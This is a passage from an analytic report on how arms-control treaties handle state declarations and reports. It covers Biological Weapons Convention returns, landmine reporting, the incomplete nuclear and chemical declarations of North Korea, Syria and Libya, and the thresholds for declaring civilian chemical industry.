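The case for neutrality is that governments with opposing interests have to trust the same depositary. If the Secretary-General could strike out Ukraine's notice, every government would have a reason to lobby him over the next one, and those that lost might stop filing with him. He could also decide wrongly. A depositary that could reject notices would in effect approve those it accepted, and if one had approved North Korea's withdrawal in 2003, the other parties would have found it much harder to keep open the question of whether North Korea had left. The test ban is the best evidence for neutrality, because a single depositary with the power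 to make the final decision on who counted as a state would probably have kept out either East Germany or the Republic of China.

A refusal would also probably achieve little. North Korea would not have readmitted inspectors if a depositary had returned its letter, and Ukraine has kept using mines after a ruling by the parties, which carries more authority than a depositary's would.

On balance, it seems better to keep the depositary neutral and have the treaty name someone else to decide disputes. The landmine treaty's parties had a meeting due within months and were able to agree on a sentence about the disputed notice, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties never managed for North Korea. Drafters can also specify what happens in the meantime, for instance that a disputed notice has no effect until the parties rule on it. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention comes close to this, but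 it depends on a government being willing to object. Drafters could give the implementing body the right to object as well.

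## Annual reports without inspections

An annual report takes more persistence than a one-time joining declaration, because officials have to gather the figures again every year, often long after the treaty's negotiators have moved on. The Biological Weapons Convention and the landmine treaty both call for reports every April, and neither has inspectors who routinely visit sites to check them. Only the landmine treaty requires the reports in its text. Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention rest on a political agreement that the parties made eleven years after the convention took effect, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much a legal duty adds.

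### The biological weapons forms

By the mid-1980s the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaty offered no way to check. At their second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They called these exchanges confidence-building measures. Scientific experts designed the reporting forms in 1987, and governments began filing them that year.

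The first version covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. The parties widened the coverage considerably in 1991 and dropped Form D, on scientific contacts, in 2011. They have not changed the forms since, according to the United Nations (2025) transcript of a briefing by Daniel Feakes, who heads the Convention's support unit. A full set, which diplomats call a return, now consists of a cover sheet and six forms.

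| Form | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 0 (cover sheet) | For each form, whether the state has nothing to declare or nothing new to declare |
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest level of containment |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence programmes and where they work |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins |
| C | How the state encourages scientists to publish and share their results |
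| E | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | Offensive and defensive biological programmes since 1946 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities |

The cover sheet lets a state declare, for each form, that it has nothing to report. The state can also let last year's answer stand, which saves the filing official work but may require readers to find an older return.

The parties originally described the measures as "politically binding", and they still disagree about what that means. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins University study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found substantial support for two opposite readings. Some officials believe a political commitment is still a commitment. They point out that the parties adopted the measures by consensus at a review conference, just as they adopt decisions on meeting dates and annual dues. Others see no obligation, since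 the treaty does not mention the forms. Later review conferences have only "urged" or "called upon" parties to file them.

Returns cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 April. States send them to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006 and which has four staff posts at the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). Most governments email a PDF, though a growing number use an online platform that the unit rebuilt in 2024. Each state chooses whether to make its return public, and most do not, but every party can read all of them with a password. The platform holds more than 2,300 returns going back to 1987.

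The unit counts the returns it receives and passes them on, but does not assess whether they are true. In this respect it is more like a depositary than like the OPCW. Feakes told the parties that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and that they were not designed for judging compliance. Still, a government that lists its biodefence laboratories every April is in effect making a periodic declaration, and other governments may well remember what it wrote.

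### What Russia admitted in 1992

Russia told the other parties in August 2025 that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987. The Soviet Union submitted the reports for the first five of those years, while secretly running the largest known biological weapons programme in history.

Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme since 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The United States and Britain pressed Moscow in private. In early 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and in April he ordered it to end.

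His government recorded the admission on Form F, which was then only a year old. In its 1992 return, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992, and so had continued for 17 years after the Convention took effect. But Russia denied that the Soviet Union had stockpiled biological weapons, and it disclosed much less about Biopreparat than defectors had.

American and British officials thought the declaration was incomplete. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites, and teams went to several civilian facilities over the next two years. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s.

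The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's annual reports do not show whether it destroyed the Soviet biological weapons programme or converted it to peaceful work, and since 2021 it has asserted that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia took the accusation to a special meeting of the parties, which reached no consensus, and then to the UN Security Council, where only China voted with it for an investigation.

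Russia has since proposed a new form for military biological work that a state does in other countries, and wants Form G to include plants that make animal vaccines. Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought these proposals were politically motivated. One expert would have liked to see such information in principle, but could not take the proposal seriously given the apparent motive.

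Form F was useful in 1992 because it gave a new government that wanted to tell the truth a routine way to do so. But the admission followed a defection, pressure from two governments and the collapse of the Soviet state, none of which happened because somebody noticed the gap in the returns. By its own account, Russia has filed every year, so a good filing record is very weak evidence that a state is telling the truth.

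### Who files

Fewer than half of the parties filed in any year before 2021. The numbers have risen steadily since then, although sources differ on the total for 2023. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns, while CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), from a newsletter on the Convention's meetings, gives 106. Late filing is a likelier reason for the gap than the four duplicates the researchers left out, such as the French version of Canada's return, since adding those back would give 108. States can file at any time after the deadline if they have to, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, so a year's total may keep growing after researchers have counted it.

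The unit received 113 returns in 2024. By December 2025 it had received 117 for that year, the sixth record in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). Those returns came from 62% of the 189 parties.

The number of returns filed by the deadline also rose, from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025, and nine parties filed for the first time in 2025. Sixty-three parties filed every year from 2020 to 2025. The remaining parties, roughly 90, file in some years but not others.

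### What officials say about filing

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers sorted the interviews by theme using 73 codes, counted how often each theme came up, and studied the most common ones closely. They reported the interviewees' opinions without judging whether they were right.

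The sample leans heavily towards states that file. The team invited more than 160 people and offices across 87 countries, but the interviewees came from only 24. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly and only two with states that had filed rarely or never. The study is therefore good evidence of what makes the forms burdensome, but much weaker evidence of why some governments do not submit them.

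Interviewees said that the official in charge spends most of the job finding out which laboratories and programmes belong in the report. These may be spread across several ministries, universities and companies. The first report takes by far the most effort, since later ones can start from the previous year's text. In small governments, the same few people also write reports for the World Health Organization and under the UN Security Council's rules on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

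Many interviewees also doubted that the results were worth the effort. They worried that some states leave things out, deliberately or not, and noted that nobody follows up on discrepancies. Parts of the forms are out of date. Outbreak news and scientific papers now appear online long before a return arrives. A good deal of risky research takes place in laboratories below the top containment level, and the forms may miss it. If few states file and few trust what they read, other governments have less reason to file.

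Some delegations had found that filling in the forms helped them learn what their own laboratories were doing and whom to call there, and identify gaps in their laws. For a small health ministry, these domestic benefits may be a better reason to file than building international confidence.

Interviewees mostly favoured practical remedies. Experienced states could coach first-time filers, who could begin with a single form and add the others over several years, an approach Japan has promoted. Interviewees also wanted better questions, for example questions about research programmes instead of requests for lists of published papers. But several warned that any extra work could drive states away. Some thought a binding duty to report would raise participation, although many wanted it only as part of a wider verification system.

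At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who prepare returns. A third said the job takes them more than two weeks, and nearly half said they needed guidance or significant help. Only 7% regularly read other countries' returns, while 29% never did and 30% hardly ever did. Officials who attend a workshop on the Convention are probably more interested than most, so actual readership is likely to be even lower.

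### What the Working Group has agreed

In 2022 the parties set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention, with reporting as one of its seven subjects. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, proposes that the support unit run a training programme on the returns and maintain a network of experts to help states that ask. States that struggle with the returns could complete them step by step, as Japan suggested. The parties would review the forms every five years, starting at the 2027 review conference.

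The draft would also have the unit compile factual information from the returns, so that governments could look for trends. Switzerland supported this because the unit currently reports only on who has filed. Iran did not want the compilation to use open sources. That restriction would rule out the easiest check available, comparing a return with published research or a vaccine company's website.

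Most of the argument in 2026 was about changes to the forms. Russia wanted the Group to commit to considering existing proposals, including its own on overseas laboratories. Other governments proposed voluntary transparency exercises. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February some delegations insisted that the text list the proposals in both areas or in neither. Peru brokered a compromise in August. Australia asked for more time to study it, then sent word that it had no objection, and the United Nations transcript shows the chair declaring paragraph 13 agreed.

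That provisionally completed the section on reporting. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that delegations accept each part on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report, and that none is bound by the parts if they do not accept the whole. The Group works by consensus and has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, and disputes over trade restrictions and verification are still open.

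Even if the session succeeds, submitting the annual reports would remain a political commitment. Switzerland and Panama have suggested that some of the forms could later become part of a verification system, but work on such a system has made little progress since talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001.

### Landmine reports

Article 7 of the landmine treaty leaves no doubt about the duty. A new party must send its first report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days after the treaty takes effect for it. After that come the yearly updates, due by 30 April, and the Secretary-General passes everything on to the other parties. The reports cover:

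- laws and other steps to carry out the treaty;
- the number and type of stockpiled mines, with lot numbers if possible;
- the location of areas that contain mines or may contain them, in as much detail as possible;
- mines that the state has kept or transferred for training in detection and clearance;
- the conversion or closure of factories;
- progress in destroying mines, and how many of each type the state has destroyed;
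- the technical features of each type it has made or owned, to help clearance teams recognise them;
- warnings to people who live near mined areas.

Nearly every party has filed a first report, and for years Tuvalu was the only one whose report was overdue. Parties file the yearly updates far less reliably. Roughly two thirds filed them in the mid-2000s, and only about half did in most years of the 2010s. The problem persisted in 2025, when the treaty's compliance committee was responsible for encouraging parties to report every year, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention.

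The reports matter because the treaty sets deadlines that depend on them. A party has four years to destroy its stockpile. The first report gives the starting figure and later ones give the number destroyed, so anyone can work out what remains. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its own in 2010, and both governments' figures showed that they still had mines to destroy. (A state that hid part of its stock at the start would pass this test, of course.)

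Parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention have ten years to clear mined areas and can ask the other parties for more time. Convention documents show that a committee of governments that follows clearance bases its observations on the annual reports, work plans and extension requests. If a party does not report on how it is destroying its mines, the compliance committee can take up the case. The parties have also chosen the annual reports as their main source for tracking their 2025–2029 action plan (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

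Independent groups also use the reports. Mine Action Review (2025) grades countries on their clearance work using the reports and other official papers. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) uses them as a source on whom governments are teaching about the danger of mines. In their reports on 2024, nineteen parties broke down their figures on the people taught by age and gender, up from eight in 2019.

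Monitors also cover activities that states have no duty to report. Landmine Monitor 2026, which Human Rights Watch helped to write, lists 15 states outside the treaty that make anti-personnel mines or keep the option to do so. One is Poland, which has had no duty to report since it withdrew. The evidence of Ukraine's new mines comes from the same report. Governments seldom volunteer this information, so an active monitor is probably more useful than a higher filing rate for finding evidence of violations.

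Under Article 8 of the treaty, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation through the Secretary-General, and the parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission. But a government has to start this process, and no one visits a country to check an ordinary annual report.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions copies this system almost exactly, with a first report due within 180 days and updates due by 30 April. It adds questions about help for victims and gives parties eight years, instead of four, to destroy their stocks. Here too, parties have filed many more first reports than regular updates. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, which is a considerable achievement, though the total is based on their own inventories.

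### Why so many reports are missing

A weak legal duty may explain part of the biological record. Nearly all landmine parties have filed at least once, whereas 35 of the 189 biological parties, or 19%, never have. But about half of the landmine parties skipped their updates in a typical year of the 2010s, even though they had a binding duty to file them. Participation in the biological exchange also grew from less than half of the parties to 62% without any change in its legal status. A binding duty seems to help most with the first report, when the government's lawyers have recently worked on joining the treaty.

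There is better evidence that many governments lack the staff or know-how to file. Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties, focusing on states that file irregularly or not at all. The number of parties that have never filed has dropped sharply over the same period. Officials also told the unit that they often have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, which training cannot fix.

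The training cannot explain the whole increase, because returns began rising after 2017, well before these events. Some parties also file despite difficult domestic situations. Libya and the State of Palestine are among the 13 of 19 Middle Eastern parties that filed in at least three of the past five years. Voluntary donations pay for most of the outreach, and Feakes warned that the gains could be reversed if the money stopped. Filing rates after such a stop would be a fairly good test of how much the outreach had helped.

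Filing has reached record levels even though hardly anyone seems to read the returns regularly, and landmine reports, which committees do use, still have large gaps. The lack of readers therefore does not explain the trend, but it probably does more harm to the quality of returns. An official who expects no questions has little reason to spend another week tracking down a laboratory missing from the return. Readers may also matter more to some states. A country that wants more time to clear its minefields needs other governments to see its figures, while a country without mines has little to gain from reporting "none" every year.

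No party to the Biological Weapons Convention is penalized for failing to file, so the lack of a penalty cannot explain why 63 parties file every year while 35 have never filed. It more plausibly explains why about 90 others file in some years and not in others. Most of them have already done the hardest return. Some have probably lost the person who knew how to do it, since 42% of the officials in the unit's poll had worked on returns for only one or two years. But if nobody complains about a missing return or asks questions about a filed one, a busy ministry can easily skip a year. The parties could discuss the returns together once a year, an inexpensive remedy that 77% of the officials polled said they would find valuable. This would make missing returns more noticeable without any change to the treaty.

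## Full declarations of weapons programmes in North Korea and Syria

The IAEA and the OPCW send inspectors to check nuclear and chemical declarations, unlike the biological and landmine reports. In 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, and in 2013 Syria declared its chemical weapons to the OPCW. Both governments listed real weapons material or real plants, but their declarations were incomplete.

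Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a declaration is correct. If a state declares 500 shells at a depot, they can go there, count them and sample a few. Checking that the declaration is complete is harder, because a 501st shell could be in any shed in the country, and searching fifty sheds without finding it reveals little about the next one. Inspectors therefore look for indirect signs, such as traces of a substance that the state denies making, or a factory that used more of an ingredient than its declared output required. Such signs can show that a declaration is incomplete long before anyone knows what is missing or where it is.

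A willing state can make it much easier to check whether its declaration is complete. South Africa admitted in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. It gave the IAEA old operating records and let inspectors go where they asked. The inspectors found nothing to suggest that its inventory was incomplete, which is about as much as a completeness test can establish.

### North Korea's plutonium

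North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. According to an IAEA document on the case, the treaty requires safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Because the requirement covered all such material, any omission was a breach, and the agency had a legal reason to look beyond what North Korea had declared.

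North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. According to a 1993 IAEA briefing to the Security Council, the report listed a nearly completed plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea said it had separated plutonium in 1990. Such a plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, which can be used in bombs. North Korea declared about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs, and said it came from a few damaged fuel rods in a single run of the plant.

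Inspectors wiped dust from the plant's equipment and sampled its waste. From these samples, laboratories could work out when the plutonium had been separated from the fuel. Reactor plutonium includes a little plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. The ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly e^(0.0485*t*) − 1 at *t* years after separation. In mid-1992, the ratio would be about 16% for plutonium separated in mid-1989, 10% for mid-1990 and 5% for mid-1991.

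If North Korea had run the plant only once, the samples should all have been the same age. Instead, they indicated that it had run the plant in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste from extracting it. The two should have contained the same mix of plutonium isotopes, because both come from the same fuel. Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the mismatch suggested that undeclared plutonium existed.

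In a conference document published by the UN (1995), North Korea said that solution from a basic plutonium extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank, and that it had told Blix so in May 1992. It also complained that Blix had demanded special inspections before his inspectors could redo their calculations. An old experiment might account for the unusual waste, but it would not explain why plutonium on the equipment dated from three different years.

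The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Waste from the other campaigns might have shown this, since reprocessing more fuel leaves more waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that North Korea had left out of its initial report. Structures of this type usually hold nuclear waste. North Korea had hidden them with planted trees and other camouflage, according to a UN account of the dispute. It refused to allow a visit, saying that both buildings were military.

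Blix then demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. Safeguards agreements let the IAEA seek access beyond its routine visits when a state's information is inadequate, but the agency had never used this power to look for undeclared material. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member governments, backed the demand on 25 February. North Korea still refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

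On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred it to the Security Council. The Board could base this finding on North Korea's refusal of access and the agency's resulting inability to verify that no material had gone to weapons, without having to prove where the plutonium was. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

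The inspectors had another chance in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. By measuring selected rods and recording where each had sat, they could have estimated how long the fuel had been there and judged whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. But North Korea removed the rods too quickly and mixed them up, and Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history this way.

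The Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea that June, and North Korea responded by leaving the IAEA. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It did not have to settle the questions about its 1992 declaration until much of the reactor project was complete. The IAEA tried to preserve the evidence in the meantime, but Blix (1996) reported no progress on keeping the information needed to check the declaration. At the end of 2002 the IAEA still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was correct and complete.

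North Korea thus received substantial benefits without correcting its declaration. The 1994 deal may still have been worthwhile, because the freeze kept North Korea from separating plutonium from the 8,000 rods for eight years. But it did little to discourage other governments from making false declarations. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's weapons programmes in 2006, the year of its first nuclear test.

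### What changed in nuclear safeguards

In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had missed the omission. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and could account for it, but these checks revealed very little about what Iraq had not declared. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at a site they had been visiting for years. An Iraqi defector had helped by describing the equipment.

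The IAEA's Board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that the agency could conduct special inspections and had to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. It also told states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. North Korea was the first serious test of this approach. The IAEA's *Report dated 16 September 1993 by the Director General* (1993) shows that inspectors there set out to verify that the country's initial report was correct and to assess whether it was complete.

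After the North Korean case, the agency made environmental sampling a standard tool, with inspectors wiping surfaces to pick up tiny traces of nuclear material. It also made more use of satellite images and information from other governments. Its analysts began to check whether everything they knew about a country was consistent, instead of auditing each plant separately. Existing agreements did not provide some of the access they wanted, so in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol for states willing to accept it.

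These changes made omissions easier to detect, but they did not solve the problem North Korea had exposed, which is that a special inspection still requires the state to let inspectors in. The agency has hardly used special inspections since 1993. If a state refuses one, the inspectors can only report the refusal to the Board, and the Board can only report it to the Security Council.

### What Syria declared in 2013

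Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state 30 days to declare its current chemical weapons and its plan for destroying them. The same declaration must list its past transfers and any production facilities it has had since 1946, even if they are no longer in use.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people, by one common estimate, in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes in response. The convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, so its declaration would normally have been due in mid-November, but governments wanted it sooner. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments, gave Syria seven days to add details to an early disclosure and 30 days to file the full declaration. Syria had until 1 November to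 destroy its production and mixing equipment, and until mid-2014 to eliminate the whole programme.

Syria submitted its declaration a few days before the deadline. It declared roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Ships carried the most dangerous chemicals abroad because destroying them during a civil war would have been slow and risky. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into the mission's trust fund.

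Syria missed some of the destruction deadlines, but by early 2016 all the chemicals removed from the country had been destroyed. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This would have been a remarkable success, but Syria's declaration was incomplete.

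### Twenty amendments

The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. The team interviewed Syrian officials, studied records and took samples at declared sites, then asked Syria to explain the discrepancies. Syria usually conceded a point only after inspectors raised it. Fadel Abdulghany, who runs a Syrian human rights group that has long documented the Assad government's abuses, writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that by October 2024 Syria had submitted 20 amendments admitting parts of the programme it had previously left out.

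The team also raised 26 formal issues with the declaration and had resolved seven of them by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Some issues concerned correctness rather than completeness. For example, Syria declared a production facility but said it had never made chemical weapons there, while the team's evidence indicated that nerve agents had been made or loaded into weapons at the site.

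Amendments to a declaration are hard to interpret. An honest government with poor records would need to file a few, so the OPCW would discourage honesty if it punished every correction. But twenty amendments over a decade, mostly in answer to inspectors' questions, look much more like the work of a government that admits only what others have already discovered.

The clearest sign that Syria's declaration omitted something came from attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. OPCW investigators concluded in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town twice and chlorine once. Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin by the time of the attacks, so it had either kept some or made more. In either case, its declaration was no longer true.

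### Suspending Syria's rights

Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can ask a state to correct a breach by a deadline. If the state does not, the parties can restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty. They can also recommend collective measures when a breach seriously damages the treaty's aims, and take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

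In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues with its original declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the parties voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed. Syria could no longer vote in the Executive Council or the annual conference, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation. It still had to make declarations, admit inspectors and destroy its weapons, and it could still attend meetings, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

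This was the first such sanction against any member state, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It came more than seven years after the false declaration, and Abdulghany argues that the use of gas triggered it, not the incomplete declaration. That is probably right, although all three demands that Syria had ignored were about declarations. The 87 governments that voted to suspend Syria probably would not have done so if it had hidden the same weapons but never used them.

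The suspension had no visible effect on Bashar al-Assad, then president. A government that had used nerve agents in a civil war was unlikely to reveal them to regain a vote in The Hague. The Security Council could have threatened much heavier penalties. It had said in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply, but in 2017 Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions over chemical attacks.

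### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. A change of government does not release a state from a treaty, so the new government inherited the old one's obligations. It invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

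Access produced results within months. Samples taken in August 2025 from rotting, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples taken in January 2026 contained another. That month, the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents. According to the UN, Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that by June the authorities had provided more than 60,000 pages and arranged 32 visits to suspected sites.

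In May 2026 inspectors visited undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said there were more than 70 munitions, and that the finds included hexamine, a stabiliser that earlier investigations had linked to the Assad government's sarin, and ingredients for sarin itself. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. Russia's delegate to the Security Council warned against assigning blame before a proper investigation, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for omitting such rockets from the 2013 declaration.

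Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions and two storage sites for the new finds, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August inspectors verified that the inventories matched these entries and watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. In early November a team identified what it believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's head told the parties, according to the Syrian state news agency article *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

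The list may never be complete, even with a cooperative government. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks in spring 2026 because of the regional war. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo before anyone could establish what they were. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect a 100% accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

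### Restoring the vote

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights only after the OPCW's head reported that the country had completed all three measures. The new government was cooperating but could not complete them quickly, because it first had to find out what the old government had hidden.

In November 2025 the parties changed the procedure to let the Executive Council decide whether to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). They added that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, when 19 of the 26 issues were still open.

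A decent argument against restoring Syria's rights before it had completed its declaration is that the next suspended government may offer partial cooperation and expect the same treatment, regardless of the decision's wording on precedents. But keeping the old condition would have punished the new officials for weapons that their predecessors had concealed from them, and might have made them less willing to report further finds. The OPCW also lost little leverage by restoring the vote, since Syria still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons. The parties' choice seems right, though they should have written a condition in 2021 that a successor government could meet.

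The prospect of recovering the vote may have encouraged Syria to cooperate, but the evidence for this is weak. The new government also wanted relief from sanctions and money for reconstruction. The day before the Council's decision, the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### Libya's second declaration

Libya corrected its chemical weapons declaration much faster. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a much larger quantity of ingredient chemicals and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors verified these stocks and watched Libya crush the bombs. By early 2011 it had destroyed about half the mustard agent.

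Rebels overthrew Gaddafi later that year, and the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons, which they declared in November. Inspectors confirmed in January 2012 that these included artillery shells that should have been on the original list. Libya finished destroying these weapons, several hundred mustard-filled munitions in all, in early 2014 with foreign help.

The new Libyan government had far less to correct than Syria's, since the omitted munitions were few and were discovered without a long dispute with inspectors. The OPCW treated the new declaration as a correction and did not suspend Libya's rights. But Libya's case is more worrying in one way, because seven years of inspections had not revealed that the shells were missing from Gaddafi's declaration, whereas Syria's had raised doubts almost from the start.

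### How the omissions came to light

| State | What it left out | What first raised doubts | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A uranium enrichment programme | A defector and inspections after a lost war | Intrusive inspections and captured documents |
| North Korea | Plutonium and probable waste sites | Samples from a declared plant, then satellite images | Nothing, because it refused access |
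| Syria | Agents, munitions and facilities | Records, interviews and samples, then sarin attacks | A new government opened sites and archives, though gaps remain |
| Libya | Mustard-filled munitions | Nothing publicly known before 2011 | A new government reported them |

Samples were the best evidence that a declaration was false, because a government can rewrite a logbook more easily than it can clean every trace from a plant. But they are poor for finding what a declaration leaves out. Defectors and documents are better for that, and satellite images gave the IAEA the exact locations of two sites in North Korea. Knowing a location is of limited use if the state refuses to let inspectors in. Iraq opened its sites after losing a war, and Syria and Libya did so fully only after their governments fell.

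These four cases are weak evidence of how often inspectors catch omissions, because nobody can count the omissions that went undetected. Libya's shells would probably still be undeclared if Gaddafi had stayed in power and kept quiet about them.

### What the false declarations made possible

Even a false declaration can help inspectors gain access. North Korea declared its reprocessing plant, so inspectors could enter it and take the samples that contradicted its account. If it had declared nothing at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, the IAEA would have had satellite pictures of a large building and a much weaker case for going inside. Because Syria declared some sites, the OPCW could take samples there and question officials.

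A written list also makes later finds easier to judge. The Syrian rockets that inspectors found in 2026 were not on the list Assad's officials had submitted thirteen years earlier, so Syria had to add them. The inspectors did not have to establish what the officials had meant to disclose.

The greatest benefit in Syria came from destroying the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients it did declare. Assad used sarin again, but he had far less material left to use, and far less could fall into other hands during the war. If governments had insisted on a complete list before starting, they would probably have destroyed very little.

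The declaration also helped Assad by removing the immediate threat of American air strikes and letting him present himself as a partner in disarmament. Some governments then treated the declared stockpile as the whole stockpile. In July 2014 John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said the deal had got 100% of the chemical weapons out of Syria, although the OPCW could vouch only for those Syria had declared. Less than three years later, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people.

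## Declaring civilian industry that could make weapons

Factories that make ink, pesticide or reactor fuel are lawful, but some of their chemicals or machines could also be used in a weapons programme. Treaties can hardly ban such factories, and if governments had to report every one, inspectors would receive more reports than they could handle. Negotiators therefore set a declaration threshold, a quantity or capacity above which a government must declare an item or activity. They can also require declarations by type, so that a government must declare any production of a certain machine, however few are made. The chemical weapons treaty relies mostly on quantities, while nuclear safeguards rely more on types.

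### Three schedules and a catch-all class

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, by their value for weapons and their use in industry. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. According to UK government guidance for companies (2016), these plants matter because they are versatile and some could switch to more dangerous products. The site counts in the table come from the OPCW (2025) and are as of the end of 2024.

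| Class | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Declared sites (open to inspection) | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 g for medicine or research; any amount for work on protection | Same | 28 (28) | 11 |
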